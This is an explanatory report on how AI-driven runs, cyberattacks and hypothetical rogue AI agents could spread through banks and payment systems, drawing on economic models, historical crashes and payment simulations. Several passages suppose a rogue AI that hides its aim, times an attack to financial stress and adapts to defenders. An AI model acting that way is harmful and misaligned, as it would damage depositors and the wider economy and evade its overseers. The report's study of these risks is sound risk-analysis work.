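Jiang and colleagues explain how a run can make a bank fail even if it sells every asset at the full market price. This fits Silicon Valley Bank, which could have sold many of its assets quickly, better than the usual explanation, in which the bank has to sell loans for less than they are worth. Suppose that after a rise in interest rates, the example bank's assets are worth 90 and its debts are still 92. It pays its depositors one percentage point less than the market rate, which saves 0.8 a year on deposits of 80. If the depositors stay for several years, that saving is worth more than the shortfall of 2. If enough of them leave, the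 bank loses the saving and fails.

They could not say how likely such runs were. Only a few of the banks they considered fragile had failed by early 2024, though the authorities had intervened in the meantime.

Borrowing can turn a slow fall in prices into a sudden sale. Suppose an investment fund buys bonds for 100, using 80 of borrowed money. Its lender requires the debt to stay at or below 85% of the bonds' value. The bonds can lose almost 6% of their value before the fund has to act. But if they fall to 93, the fund must immediately sell bonds worth more than 6 to repay part of the loan, while a fund with no debt could wait.

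Many weak banks have had extra time because their depositors were slow to react. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, a bank is more exposed to a run when more of its depositors are "awake", meaning ready to withdraw if the bank weakens. AI agents that checked the financial accounts of a company's banks every morning and moved its cash accordingly would make many more depositors react this way. Some insolvent banks would then close sooner and with smaller losses, but solvent banks would also have less time to recover.

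### How AI could shorten a crisis

The economists Jon Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, think AI could make crises much faster. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024), they argue that a bank or fund hit by a shock basically chooses between running (selling assets and withdrawing its money from others) and staying. People need time to gather information and agree on what to do, but an AI system can decide and act almost immediately, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours.

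The model has many investors, some human and some AI. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds what the financial system can withstand. Staying costs an investor c, and brings in b if there is no crisis. An investor who runs pays and receives nothing. Each investor has slightly different information about how strong the system is and has to guess what the others will do.

Suppose c is 1 and b is 2. Staying then gains 1 if there is no crisis and loses 1 if there is, so investors stay only if they think a crisis is less than 50% likely. An investor who is exactly undecided thinks the share of other investors who run is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%. If everyone who tries to run succeeds, a crisis therefore occurs whenever the system cannot withstand the exit of half the investors.

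Human investors may be too slow to get out. If p is the chance that a human's attempt succeeds and m is the share of investors that are AI, which always succeed, a crisis occurs when the system's strength is below

(c/b) × [(1 − m)p + m].

With p at 0.6, the threshold is 30% if all the investors are human and 40% if half of them are AI. A system that could withstand the exit of 35% of investors would be safe if they were all human but suffer a crisis if half were AI. The fast investors do more damage when they run, which gives everyone else more reason to run.

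Better information, by contrast, leaves the threshold where it is but makes the change there more abrupt, so that nearly everyone stays on one side and nearly everyone runs on the other. If many AI systems also rely on the same data, they may all react together to a signal that has little to do with how strong the financial system really is, and none of this requires a rogue AI.

The model helps explain why AI might make runs easier to start, but it does not produce the estimate of minutes or hours, because each investor chooses only once and no time passes. Danielsson and Uthemann base that estimate on how fast computers trade and on earlier market crashes. Stock markets already move at that speed, but a bank's long-term loans don't. The speed of deposit withdrawals depends on payment systems' opening hours and limits on how much a customer can send.

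The model also assumes that AI has better information than people, but the paper argues elsewhere that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because crises are rare and each differs from those in the historical data. If this is right, AI systems might run when they don't need to, or stay when they should leave.

Danielsson and Uthemann also think AI could make the system more stable. When a shock is not too serious, the most profitable response is often to hold assets or buy what frightened people are selling. An AI system that can distinguish a bank with a computer failure from one with bad loans might keep money in the sound bank while human lenders panicked. In their model, better information also prevents some needless withdrawals when the system is strong.

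Which effect is stronger may depend on how quickly the authorities can help. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of lecture slides, Danielsson expects AI systems to react within seconds and withdraw money within minutes or hours, while official help takes days or weeks. He adds that an AI system that expects no help in time is more likely to run. If central banks could credibly promise to lend within minutes, some of these runs might not start.

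### The double coincidence

Speed alone does not make an attack dangerous to the whole economy. *Cyber risk as systemic risk* (Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae, 2016) considers the failure of a country's cash machines, or even its payment system, for a few days. It argues that in normal times people would recognise the problem as temporary. The failure would be costly and annoying, but a financial crisis would be highly unlikely.

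They thought the same failure on 1 October 2008 could have had a very different effect. They wrote that people were already turning bank balances into cash, and that the eurozone and the United Kingdom were close to running out of it, perhaps within hours. Any interruption could have destroyed the confidence that was left. In their view, banks' excessive risk-taking is the root cause of a crisis, and a cyberattack can only trigger one.

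Danielsson now calls this the double coincidence, meaning that an attack becomes systemic only if it hits when the financial system is already under stress. If a bank misses a payment in calm times, other banks and customers treat it as a technical fault, but during a crisis they may take it as a sign that the bank has run out of money and hold back their own payments.

An attack at a random time will rarely coincide with the worst phase of a financial crisis. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites data showing that a typical rich country suffers a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. If the worst phase lasts a month, a single randomly timed attack has about one chance in 500 of falling within it. But if AI made serious attacks so easy that one occurred every month, the worst month of each crisis would, on average, contain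 one.

An attacker who can wait does not need luck to strike when the financial system is already under stress, because signs of stress such as banks' borrowing costs and market volatility are public. Danielsson thinks a hostile state would have the patience to wait for them. But it would have to keep its access to many systems hidden for years while banks continually replaced software and looked for intruders. In 2016, he and his colleagues thought only the largest states could manage this. By 2026, he was warning that the most capable AI models could do work that had once required skilled human attackers.

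A rogue AI may not plan to strike when the financial system is under stress. An agent that broke into a bank during an unrelated task would do so at a random time, much as computer failures happen at random, and the system would probably be calm. To choose its moment, the agent would have to want the damage, or something the damage would bring, and pursue that aim for a long time without anyone noticing.

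The attacker could also try to cause the stress first. Danielsson suggests that a state might raise doubts about some banks before the main attack, for instance with a false report. This would get around part of the condition. A false report can spread fear in an afternoon, but it does not make banks short of equity or dependent on funding that can be withdrawn quickly. Those weaknesses take years to develop. The historical evidence from Correia and colleagues suggests that most strong banks would survive the fear, so the attacker would still need to find weak ones.

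The condition matters least for an attack that does both kinds of damage, such as one that destroys the records of several large banks and their back-up copies. An attack on the payment system could also stop central bank loans from reaching the banks that needed them. Danielsson and colleagues accepted in 2016 that a colossal attack that disabled many systems and their back-ups might be enough. So the double coincidence is better understood as a strong tendency than a rule. It rests mainly on reasoning about what might have happened in 2008, since there are few crises to test it on.

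It also adds to the doubt about how much banks' survival of past cyberattacks proves, since most of those attacks happened in calm times.

### Sudden and gradual harm compared

Sudden harm includes both a stoppage of payments and a large loss of assets, which need different remedies.

| | Payments stop suddenly | A large loss arrives at once | Losses arrive over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Little or none | Little, though weak banks may be visible beforehand | Often years, unless the losses are hidden |
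| Reversibility | High if the records survive | Low without new capital | Depends on whether earnings hold up |
| Who bears the loss | People and firms waiting for money | Owners, then creditors and the deposit insurer | Owners and borrowers, then the insurer and slow creditors |
| Policy that helps most | Repairs and emergency lending | Enough equity in advance, or new equity afterwards | Honest accounts and early action by supervisors |

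A stoppage is the most dramatic kind of harm but may be the easiest to undo. If a bank restores its systems on Thursday, it can still send Tuesday's payments two days late, and its equity is almost unchanged. The harm lasts if, by Thursday, a supplier has gone bankrupt or other banks have called in loans to raise cash. Gradual harm is much less visible on any given day but may never reverse. Repairing a bank's systems would not bring back customers who have permanently moved to an AI competitor.

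Who bears the loss depends on who has had time to withdraw their money. Suppose the bank closes with assets of 90 and debts of 92, and 40 of the debt is uninsured. If nobody has withdrawn and all creditors rank equally, the deposit insurer bears about 1.1 of the missing 2 and the uninsured creditors bear the rest. If the uninsured creditors saw the failure coming and withdrew their 40, the insurer bears all of it. Warning therefore lets well-informed creditors pass their share of the loss to others.

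Speed can have the same effect among professional investors. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, its lenders rushed to sell the shares they held as security. According to Danielsson, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse, one of the slowest, lost $5.5 billion. When losses are gradual, banks can also charge borrowers higher rates, which passes part of the cost to people who had nothing to do with the original loss.

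The effect of a loss also depends on whether banks bear it. Danielsson makes this point about the debt that funds the AI boom. If that debt goes bad, losses at pension funds and insurers stay with them and the people whose money they manage, but losses at banks can reduce lending and disrupt payments.

A policy that works for one kind of harm may do little for another. In March 2023 the American authorities let banks borrow against the face value of their bonds, which was higher than the market value. Amit Seru, one of Jiang's co-authors, noted in slides that this made runs at similar banks less likely in the short term but did not remove the losses. If a bank has lost its equity, such a loan may only give uninsured creditors time to withdraw their money.

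In *The next financial crisis could spiral into mutual destruction* (2026), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jean-Pierre Landau argue that the damage from a crisis depends less on the first shock than on the response. The authorities can work out their response to a gradual loss as they go, but they have to settle most of their response to a sudden one in advance, including who may borrow and against what collateral.

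Danielsson and Uthemann propose automatic facilities that would lend as soon as a crisis began. These could stop a panic at sound banks before it did much harm. But they would have to rely on figures from the banks' computers, and those figures might be wrong after a cyberattack.

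## Historical cases: market crashes, bank runs and computer failures

No rogue AI has caused a banking crisis, but parts of such a crisis have happened for other reasons. Automatic selling has triggered more selling, banks' computers have stopped, and depositors have emptied a bank within two days. Most of these events ended without a recession, even when the sums were enormous.

### Market crashes

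On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American share prices fell 22.6%, and trading volume was more than three times that of a normal heavy day. Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a popular strategy that limits losses by selling according to a rule as prices fall.

Suppose a fund worth 100 wants never to fall below 80. One simple rule is to hold shares worth three times the gap between the fund's value and 80, so the fund starts with 60 in shares and 40 in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund is worth 94 and the gap is 14. The rule now allows 42 in shares, but the fund still holds 54, so it must sell 12. One fund can do this without affecting the market. If many do it on the same day, their sales lower prices and they must all sell again, even though none of them is malfunctioning. According to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*, this kind of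 repeated selling made the crash faster.

*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) calls the crash a major systemic shock that severely impaired how markets worked. Fears about which firms were still solvent also disrupted payments between banks. Before trading opened on Tuesday, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, promised to supply cash to the financial system. The American economy kept growing, and the next recession did not begin until July 1990.

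The flash crash of 6 May 2010 lasted less than an hour. Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe when an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth more than $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This rule can speed up selling in a panic, because frightened traders pass contracts back and forth, and the program sells faster as volume rises.

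The CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and securities markets, treated this sale as the trigger in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought there was no single cause. In *Crash Cart* (2010), he noted that buyers had already become scarce and that traders who exploit price differences between markets spread the disruption within minutes. Share indices fell by about 5% in that time, then regained most of the loss almost as quickly after an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange had paused trading for five seconds.

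In 2012 a software error nearly destroyed a single firm, the broker Knight Capital. Knight had left an unused function in the software that sent its orders to market, and new code accidentally activated it. The function could not detect when an order had been filled. On 1 August, according to the SEC, the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reported that the loss pushed the firm close to bankruptcy, but investors rescued it and it later merged with a competitor.

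Knight's software acted against the wishes of everyone at the firm, as a rogue AI would, but it had no aim and did nothing to keep itself running. The loss did not spread beyond Knight's owners and rescuers, and other brokers kept working.

### Computer failures and cyberattacks

In 1985 the Bank of New York handled a large share of the trade in US government bonds. It received bonds from sellers, paid for them, passed them on to buyers and collected the buyers' money. On 21 November a software failure left the bank able to receive bonds but not send them out. Money left the bank's account at the Federal Reserve each time a bond arrived, but the buyers didn't pay because they hadn't received their bonds.

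The Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank 'Glitch'* reported that the bank was at one point $30 billion in the red and that the trouble nearly spread through the whole banking system. The Federal Reserve lent the bank $22.6 billion overnight, a record at the time. The Fed's New York branch halted the bank's securities transfers for about an hour and a half the next morning, which gave staff time to sort out the records and start collecting payment. In the end, the effects on the market were small.

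The bank could borrow so much because the fault had left it holding about $23 billion of government bonds that belonged with its customers, and it could pledge these as security. RealClearMarkets' *There's Much More Going On Than You've Been Led to Believe* (2021) asks what would have happened if the bonds had been junk bonds, which are issued by risky companies. The Federal Reserve might then have had to choose between a badly secured loan and a halt in payments. Lending so readily also has a drawback, because banks may spend too little on safeguards if they expect a loan whenever their systems fail (Ennis and Price, *Discount Window Lending*, 2015).

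In 2023 the Bank of New York, now called BNY Mellon, was the creditor in a similar failure. On 8 November, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, hit the American brokerage of the Chinese bank ICBC. The brokerage could not use its own systems and temporarily owed BNY Mellon $9 billion for unsettled trades in government bonds. That was almost 19 times the brokerage's capital, which was $480.7 million according to IT Brew's *Ransomware hits world's largest bank, raising concerns about security of financial sector* (2023).

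ICBC put cash into the brokerage to pay off the debt, and staff kept trading by hand, the South China Morning Post reported. Some trade details reached other firms on USB sticks. BNY Mellon asked the Federal Reserve several times to keep its payment system, Fedwire, open longer, according to the NZ Herald, and disconnected the brokerage until an outside firm could confirm that the brokerage's systems were safe. Disruption to the wider market was limited, but the brokerage's parent was one of the largest banks in the world. An independent firm with the same capital would have had to find $9 billion elsewhere.

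Both of these accounts are about a single institution. Kotidis and Schreft (2025), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, measured what happens to other banks. They studied a cyberattack that forced a technology supplier to the banking sector offline for several days. The attack worked as a natural experiment because it hit the supplier's customers and spared other banks, and nobody had chosen the two groups by financial strength. Comparing the groups' daily payments therefore shows the outage's effect.

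The supplier's customers had trouble sending payments, even though the Federal Reserve gave them extra time. Back-up arrangements at the banks and the supplier reduced this effect by more than half, and large banks coped better than small ones. But other banks did not receive the payments that these customers could not send. Suppose a bank that has not been attacked has reserves of 10 and expects to receive 50 and send 55. If only 30 arrives, it is 15 short.

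*Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022), an earlier version of the study, traced how banks in this position coped. Those with plenty of reserves used them. Of the rest, smaller banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve and larger ones borrowed from other banks. If these methods had failed, the banks would have held back their own payments and left more banks short. That did not happen, partly because banks could send payments after normal hours.

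This is probably the most useful case for judging an AI attack, because it involved a real attacker, a shared supplier and an outage of more than one day. It supports the view that banks can absorb such an outage, though the banks in this case had help from a central bank whose own systems were working. Their reserves were enough for a few days, but an attack on several suppliers, or one that lasted weeks, would have used them up.

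### Silicon Valley Bank

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and planned to raise new equity. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day. By the following morning they had asked for another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank. Together, the two amounts were more than four-fifths of its deposits.

Earlier runs that seemed fast were much slower than this. In March 1985, Home State Savings Bank in Ohio announced a loss linked to the failure of a securities dealer and lost 23% of its deposits over three days, according to Federal Reserve History. The Federal Reserve tried to speed up loans to similar savings banks, but the paperwork for pledging collateral took too long, and the state temporarily closed all the savings banks with private rather than federal deposit insurance. A bank that loses a quarter of its deposits in a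 day has even less time for paperwork, so American authorities now encourage banks to arrange collateral in advance.

The trouble in 2023 spread to other banks, two of which also failed that spring. To stop it, the authorities promised to repay all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including uninsured ones. The banks that suffered most were those most exposed to the rise in interest rates, which had also caused Silicon Valley Bank's losses. The United States did not go into recession that year.

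The run was extremely fast, but the bank was hardly healthy. The run is good evidence of how quickly depositors can now leave once they have a reason, but much weaker evidence on whether an attacker could give them a reason to leave a bank that had lost nothing.

### Whether losses or panics come first

A few famous cases cannot show whether panic causes economic damage or merely accompanies it. Some economists, including Ben Bernanke, consider panic central to banking crises. Others think that losses cause most of the damage and that people panic when they notice them. If the first group is right, an attacker who could start a panic might cause a recession without destroying anything of value.

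Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020), in *Banking Crises without Panics*, tested these views with data from 46 countries between 1870 and 2016. They used falls in bank share prices as a sign of losses, since these prices exist for many periods with no reliable accounting records. They counted an episode as a panic if lenders suddenly refused to renew the short-term debt of a large part of the banking system. This let them study periods when banks had large losses without a panic, including crises that historians had forgotten.

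Bank shares usually fell a long way before a panic began, which suggests that most panics were a response to earlier losses. Even without a panic, GDP was 2.7% lower three years after a 30% fall in bank shares, according to MIT News' *Not all banking crises involve panics*. With a panic, it was 3.4% lower, according to INET, the institute that funded the research.

The difference of 0.7 points probably understates the harm a panic can do, because it comes from comparing episodes with equal falls in bank share prices. Panics lower those prices further by forcing banks to sell assets cheaply, and the comparison leaves out that part of the harm. The estimates are also predictions and do not prove that the banks' losses caused the fall in output. Investors may sell bank shares because they already see a recession coming. Still, if panics alone regularly caused deep recessions, the data should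 contain many panics that struck before banks had lost much, and Baron and his colleagues found few.

This suggests that gradual disruption by AI could be more dangerous than it first appears. If AI slowly ruined many of the banks' borrowers, the banks could lose so much equity that they cut lending, and output could fall without a sudden crisis.

### How often runs destroyed sound banks

Correia and colleagues estimated how many American bank failures could have been caused by runs. Their data cover about 37,000 banks, of which more than 5,000 failed. The years before 1934 are the most useful because there was no federal deposit insurance to stop runs. In those years, deposits at failing banks fell by an average of 13% just before they failed, compared with 2% in later failures.

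Creditors' low recoveries suggest that most failed banks were already insolvent when depositors ran. Correia and colleagues estimated how many were still solvent, using the records of the official receivers who wound up failed national banks.

Suppose a bank had assets of 100 on its books and debts of 90. If the receiver collected 52, the average, and closure had destroyed a fifth of the assets' value, they were worth 65 before closure and the bank was deeply insolvent. If the receiver instead collected 85 and closure had destroyed a tenth of their value, the assets were worth about 94 before closure, and the run may have caused a solvent bank to fail.

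Nobody can observe how much value a bank's closure destroys, or how much a failed bank would have been worth as a continuing business, beyond its loans and bonds. Correia and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with different assumptions, counting a bank as having suffered a run if it lost more than 7.5% of its deposits just before failing.

| Assumed share of asset value lost through closure | Assumed extra value as a continuing business | Failures that a run on a solvent bank could explain |
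|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | under 8% |
| 5% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | 22% |

They regard the last row as extreme. The receivers were experienced and often held assets for years to avoid fire sales, and the median case took six years to finish. Even so, one failure in five would be a lot in a modern banking system, and a solvent bank in this table may still have been weak.

The bank examiners of the time blamed runs even less often. In their official classifications, runs and shortages of cash account for less than 2% of failures. But these records are incomplete for the Great Depression and missing for 1932 and 1933, when runs may have mattered most.

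The best-known dispute is about the Bank of United States, which failed in New York in December 1930. The economist Milton Friedman called it a perfectly good bank that a run had destroyed, and he and Anna Schwartz saw its failure as a turning point in the Depression. Later researchers disagreed. Correia and colleagues recount in their review of the evidence that the bank had grown very quickly, lent heavily on property while prices were falling and used fraud to hide its weakness. Examiners had known about these problems well before the run. Economists could still argue decades later about whether the bank was sound, which suggests that its depositors could have known very little about its condition at the time of the run.

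### Runs that began with false news

Studies of failed banks leave out banks that survived runs. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) covers both, using AI language models to search old newspapers for reports of runs. It identifies 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Its database includes about 95% of the events at national banks that other historians and a group of students had listed by hand.

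More banks survived a run than failed. The risk depended heavily on the bank's condition, which Correia and colleagues judged from its accounts for the previous year. The table shows how many percentage points a run added to a national bank's chance of failing in the same year. Without a run, that chance was below 1%.

| Run | Rise in the chance of failure |
|---|---:|
| Average run | 38 points |
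| Run on a bank in the weakest tenth | 59 points |
| Run on a bank in the strongest tenth | about 10 points |
| Run that began with false news | 11 points |

The figure for the strongest banks is probably too high, because some banks whose accounts looked good were hiding losses or fraud, and depositors were right to run from them.

Bank runs that began with false news are the closest historical match for a run started by an attacker's forged announcement. Only 53 of these runs occurred at national banks. In one case, newspapers reported that the First National Bank of Minneapolis had stopped paying, when they meant the First National Bank of Memphis. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered to watch a famous boxer deposit his money, and other people mistook the crowd for a run and joined it. Among the strongest third of banks, runs like these added almost nothing to the chance of failure.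 The few banks that failed after such runs were weak or fraudulent.

Sound banks often calmed their depositors by paying out quickly or displaying their cash, sometimes by having a truckload delivered to the door. More than a quarter of the surviving banks temporarily suspended withdrawals. Newspapers mentioned help from the local clearinghouse in about a tenth of all runs. Clearinghouses were associations through which banks settled payments, and they could lend to a member or inspect its books and vouch for it.

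Runs on weak banks also reduced a city's manufacturing by about 5%, while runs that began with false news had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that a rumour alone could not bring down a sound banking system, although 53 runs is a small sample.

The result is less certain to apply to modern banks. After the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, most runs ended with the bank failing. Correia and colleagues suggest that the Federal Reserve may have either prevented needless runs, leaving only runs on banks that could not be saved, or displaced the clearinghouses that used to save sound banks. If the second explanation is right, a modern bank depends more on the central bank than its predecessors did on any single lender.

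### Why some shocks ended within a day

The amount of money involved does not explain which shocks were contained. The Bank of New York's emergency loan was about 50 times Knight Capital's loss, but Knight nearly went bankrupt and the bank did not. The bank held bonds that buyers were waiting to pay for, so a loan could cover the gap until its software worked again. Knight had lost its money, and only new equity could replace it.

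Knight's loss did not spread, but Silicon Valley Bank's did. Other brokers did not have Knight's faulty code, and everyone could see this because their orders were going through normally. Many banks had made the same kind of investment as Silicon Valley Bank, and depositors had good reason to look for those banks. A permanent loss therefore seems to spread when other institutions share its cause and have little equity or many uninsured depositors. The 1987 crash destroyed far more wealth than either loss, but most of it belonged to people and funds that owned shares, so banks could keep lending.

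Help also had to arrive quickly. The Bank of New York got its loan the same day because the Federal Reserve could see the government bonds it was lending against, and ICBC's brokerage had a rich parent company that knew it was worth saving. The savings banks in 1985 also had assets, but took too long to turn them into acceptable collateral.

A pause helped in several of these cases. The futures market paused for five seconds in 2010, and the Bank of New York had a pause of an hour and a half in 1985. In the old bank runs, almost 40% of the banks suspended withdrawals on the first day. A pause gives people time to check whether the shares, bonds or loans are still worth something, so it helps most when they are. It would not have replaced the money that Silicon Valley Bank had lost. Halting payments can also leave other banks short of cash, as the attack on the technology supplier did, while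 halting share trading mostly avoids this problem.

### An opponent that adapts

There is no record in any of these cases of an attacker who watched the response and changed plans to defeat it. Software faults cannot adapt in this way, and neither could the false report about a bank in Minneapolis after the newspaper corrected it. People did carry out the attack on ICBC's brokerage. PYMNTS's *Hackers Claim ICBC Paid to End Ransomware Attack* says that someone speaking for the ransomware gang LockBit told Reuters that ICBC had paid a ransom, though Reuters could not confirm this. If the claim is true, the attackers had no further interest in keeping the brokerage closed.

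A hostile state or a rogue AI that wanted the disruption itself would have such an interest. The Federal Reserve could lend to the Bank of New York overnight because everyone expected the fault to be fixed by the next day or soon after. If a new failure followed each repair, the loan would keep growing, and lenders would start to wonder whether the bank's records were correct. Back-up arrangements halved the effect of the attack on the technology supplier, but as far as the published account shows, the attacker did not interfere with them.

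Precautions that are sensible when one bank is under suspicion could cause harm if many were. BNY Mellon disconnected ICBC's brokerage until an outside firm had checked it. If banks disconnected from thirty others at the same time, and only a few firms could carry out the checks, the precaution would stop more payments than the attack itself.

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) point out a related weakness in the statistics, which is that attackers can choose their targets as well as their timing. The figure of 11 points for false news is an average over banks that happened to be hit by it. An attacker who could read the banks' accounts would have picked the weakest, where the average run added 59 points. Many of those banks would have failed eventually, but runs on weak banks were also the ones that reduced manufacturing, so making several fail early, in the same week, could do real damage.

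Sound banks would be harder targets than weak ones, even for an adaptive opponent. Strong banks have usually survived panics, so the opponent would have to do more than frighten people. It would also have to stop the banks from paying out, borrowing or proving that they were solvent, and keep doing so while engineers, supervisors and other banks worked against it. Each attempt would give these defenders more evidence about how it was getting in.

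The panics between 1863 and 1934 are a partial precedent for this scenario, because they included many runs at once. A run that followed another in the same city was less likely than usual to end in the bank's failure, because nervous depositors were often running from healthy banks. Those banks could still open, pay out cash and show their books to an inspector. A modern bank under a sustained attack on its computers might be unable to do any of these things, and no large banking system has had to manage without them for weeks.

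## Simulations: what models say an attack on payments would cost

Economists have simulated attacks on payments by taking data on real payments or balance sheets, assuming an attack has succeeded, and working out who would run short of cash. They don't estimate how likely the attack is. Like the models of contagion, most of this work applies whether or not AI caused the disruption.

### How a stopped bank drains the others

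American banks send most of their large payments to each other through Fedwire. A payment takes effect as soon as Fedwire receives the sending bank's request, and the receiving bank doesn't have to do anything. So if a bank's computers fail, it can't send money but still receives it in its account at the Federal Reserve.

Suppose banks A, B and C each have reserves of 30. Every day A and B send each other 20, and A and C send each other 10, so all three normally end the day with 30. Then an attack stops A from sending payments.

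| Reserves at the end of the day | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal day | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| First day of the attack | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Second day of the attack | 90 | −10 | 10 |

The total is still 90, so no money has disappeared. But on the second day B must borrow 10 or leave 10 of its payments unsent. If B and C knew about the attack in time, they could protect themselves by not paying A, but then A's customers would not receive what they were owed.

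*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) calls the attacked bank a "liquidity black hole". Something similar happened on 11 September 2001, when the attacks in New York damaged banks' communications. Some banks that had trouble sending payments built up more cash than they wanted, while others kept extra cash because they didn't know what payments they would receive.

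### A day without one large bank

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee used data on Fedwire payments from 2018, when banks sent about $2.8 trillion on an average day. The five most active banks sent almost half of it. For each day of the year, the economists removed every payment sent by one of these five, left all other payments as they were, and recalculated the other banks' reserves.

They called a bank impaired if its reserves ended the day more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days. (The standard deviation measures how much the reserves usually vary.) A bank whose reserves average 100, with a standard deviation of 10, would be impaired if it ended the day with less than 80. Reserves that low are unusual for this bank, but it could still pay everyone.

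On average, only 6% of the other banks were impaired, but they held 38% of the assets. The two figures differ so much because the largest banks send much of their money to each other. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the average at 31% of the network. "Impaired" means that the banks were unusually short of reserves, not that they had failed. Many of them would own government bonds that they could sell or borrow against.

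In this first calculation, the other banks keep paying as usual. Eisenbach and colleagues then assume that a bank stops sending payments for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceed its incoming ones by more than at any time in 2018. This protects the bank's own cash but leaves other banks short, and some of them then stop paying too.

Hoarding of this kind raised the impaired share by only about 1%, because the cash a bank saves partly offsets the cash others lose. It had a larger effect on payments. Unsent payments, including the attacked bank's own, could total more than 2.5 times the country's daily GDP, and the hoarding banks alone held back 0.75 times daily GDP on average.

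These comparisons with GDP don't measure lost output. Fedwire carries roughly thirty times daily GDP on an ordinary day, because banks and investors move the same money many times over. So if payments worth 2.5 times daily GDP fail, perhaps a twelfth of Fedwire's usual business doesn't happen. Most of the payments that hoarding banks held back were transfers between financial firms, and banks might be able to settle some of those by other means.

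### Longer attacks and worse times

The shortage grows each day the attacked bank stays offline. Eisenbach and colleagues calculated how much cash the impaired banks would need to get back to their thresholds. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) repeats the exercise for 2020.

| Average cash shortage | After one day | After five days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | $122 billion | $1 trillion |
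| 2020 | $120 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| March 2020 | $164 billion | almost $1.5 trillion |

By the fifth day in the 2018 simulation, 37% of banks had used up their reserves. The Federal Reserve could create and lend the missing trillion dollars, which would have expanded its balance sheet by more than a fifth. It should get the money back once the attacked bank can send payments again, so the table shows how much banks would need to borrow, not how much anyone would lose.

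March 2020 was worse because the Covid-19 pandemic had just hit financial markets. Investors traded much more than usual, which meant more payments. At the five most active banks, daily payments rose from about four times reserves to almost six times, and their share of all payments rose by about three percentage points. At the peak in early March, an attack on one of them would have impaired banks responsible for about 60% of payments, compared with an average of about 40% for the year. The figure then fell sharply as the Federal Reserve put large amounts of cash into the banking system to calm markets.

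These simulations provide some of the only numerical evidence on Danielsson's double coincidence, the claim that an attack becomes systemic only if the system is already under stress. They partly support it, because the same attack did about 50% more harm in a bad month, but that increase is much smaller than the gap he describes between a nuisance and a crisis. However, his argument relies on frightened people withdrawing their money, which the simulations leave out.

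Even in a calm year, an attacker could have a larger effect by choosing the day. In the 2018 data, the effect was about 11% larger on days that Eisenbach and colleagues could identify as busy from published research, and 63% larger on the worst day for each bank. To find that worst day in advance, an attacker would have to know other banks' payments as well as the target's.

### Attacks on several banks

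Another simulation disables a technology supplier that serves several large and medium-sized banks. On average, the outage impaired banks with 60% of the assets. The simulation assumes that none of the supplier's customers could send payments, which is a severe assumption because back-up arrangements helped considerably in the real attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied.

Eisenbach and colleagues also asked whether an attacker could reach a large bank through smaller, less protected ones. On 23 of the 250 payment days in 2018, a group of American banks, each with assets below $10 billion, could have impaired at least one of the five most active banks by failing to pay. Including the American branches of foreign banks raised this to 180 days, and on half of those, one or two institutions were enough. These branches often have few assets but send very large payments.

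The economists chose each group with hindsight, and on some days the large bank was probably close to its threshold anyway. Still, a supervisor who judges a bank's importance by its assets could overlook a branch that matters a lot to the payment system.

A third possibility is an attack on a system that settles only the difference between banks' payments. Two such systems, CHIPS for dollar payments and CLS for currency trades, each handled about $1.7 trillion a day. If CHIPS stopped and banks sent every payment separately through Fedwire, the extra payments would average three times the banks' reserves. For CLS, they would average twice the banks' reserves. Banks can use the same reserves several times a day, so payments wouldn't necessarily stop, but money would have to move between banks much faster than usual while everyone was nervous about sending it.

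### Whether large banks could survive the withdrawals

Duffie and Younger (2019), in *Cyber Runs*, reached a more reassuring result for a different scenario, in which news of an attack on one bank frightens companies and investment funds into withdrawing their deposits from other large banks as well. These customers need their money every day to pay wages and settle trades, so they may leave a bank they consider solvent because they fear being locked out of their accounts.

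The economists studied twelve of the largest American financial institutions, using accounts from the third quarter of 2018. They held more than $2.8 trillion in deposits from companies and other institutions. Their reserves covered about 25% of these deposits. Government bonds and similar assets covered another 37%, and mortgage-backed securities that take longer to sell covered 15%. The total was 78%, which differs from the sum of these figures because of rounding.

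In the adverse scenario, half of these deposits leave within 30 business days. In the severe one, three-quarters leave, including 30% of the total on the first day. Duffie and Younger tested both on an average "money-center" bank, a large bank that deals heavily with other financial firms. It survived the adverse run comfortably. In the severe run it had moderate shortages, because the money from selling a bond arrives only the next day. A bank with deposits of 100 and reserves of 25 would lose 30 and be 5 short on the first afternoon. It could borrow the 5 against its bonds, and Duffie and Younger expected the Federal Reserve to lend readily, as it did to the Bank of New York in 1985.

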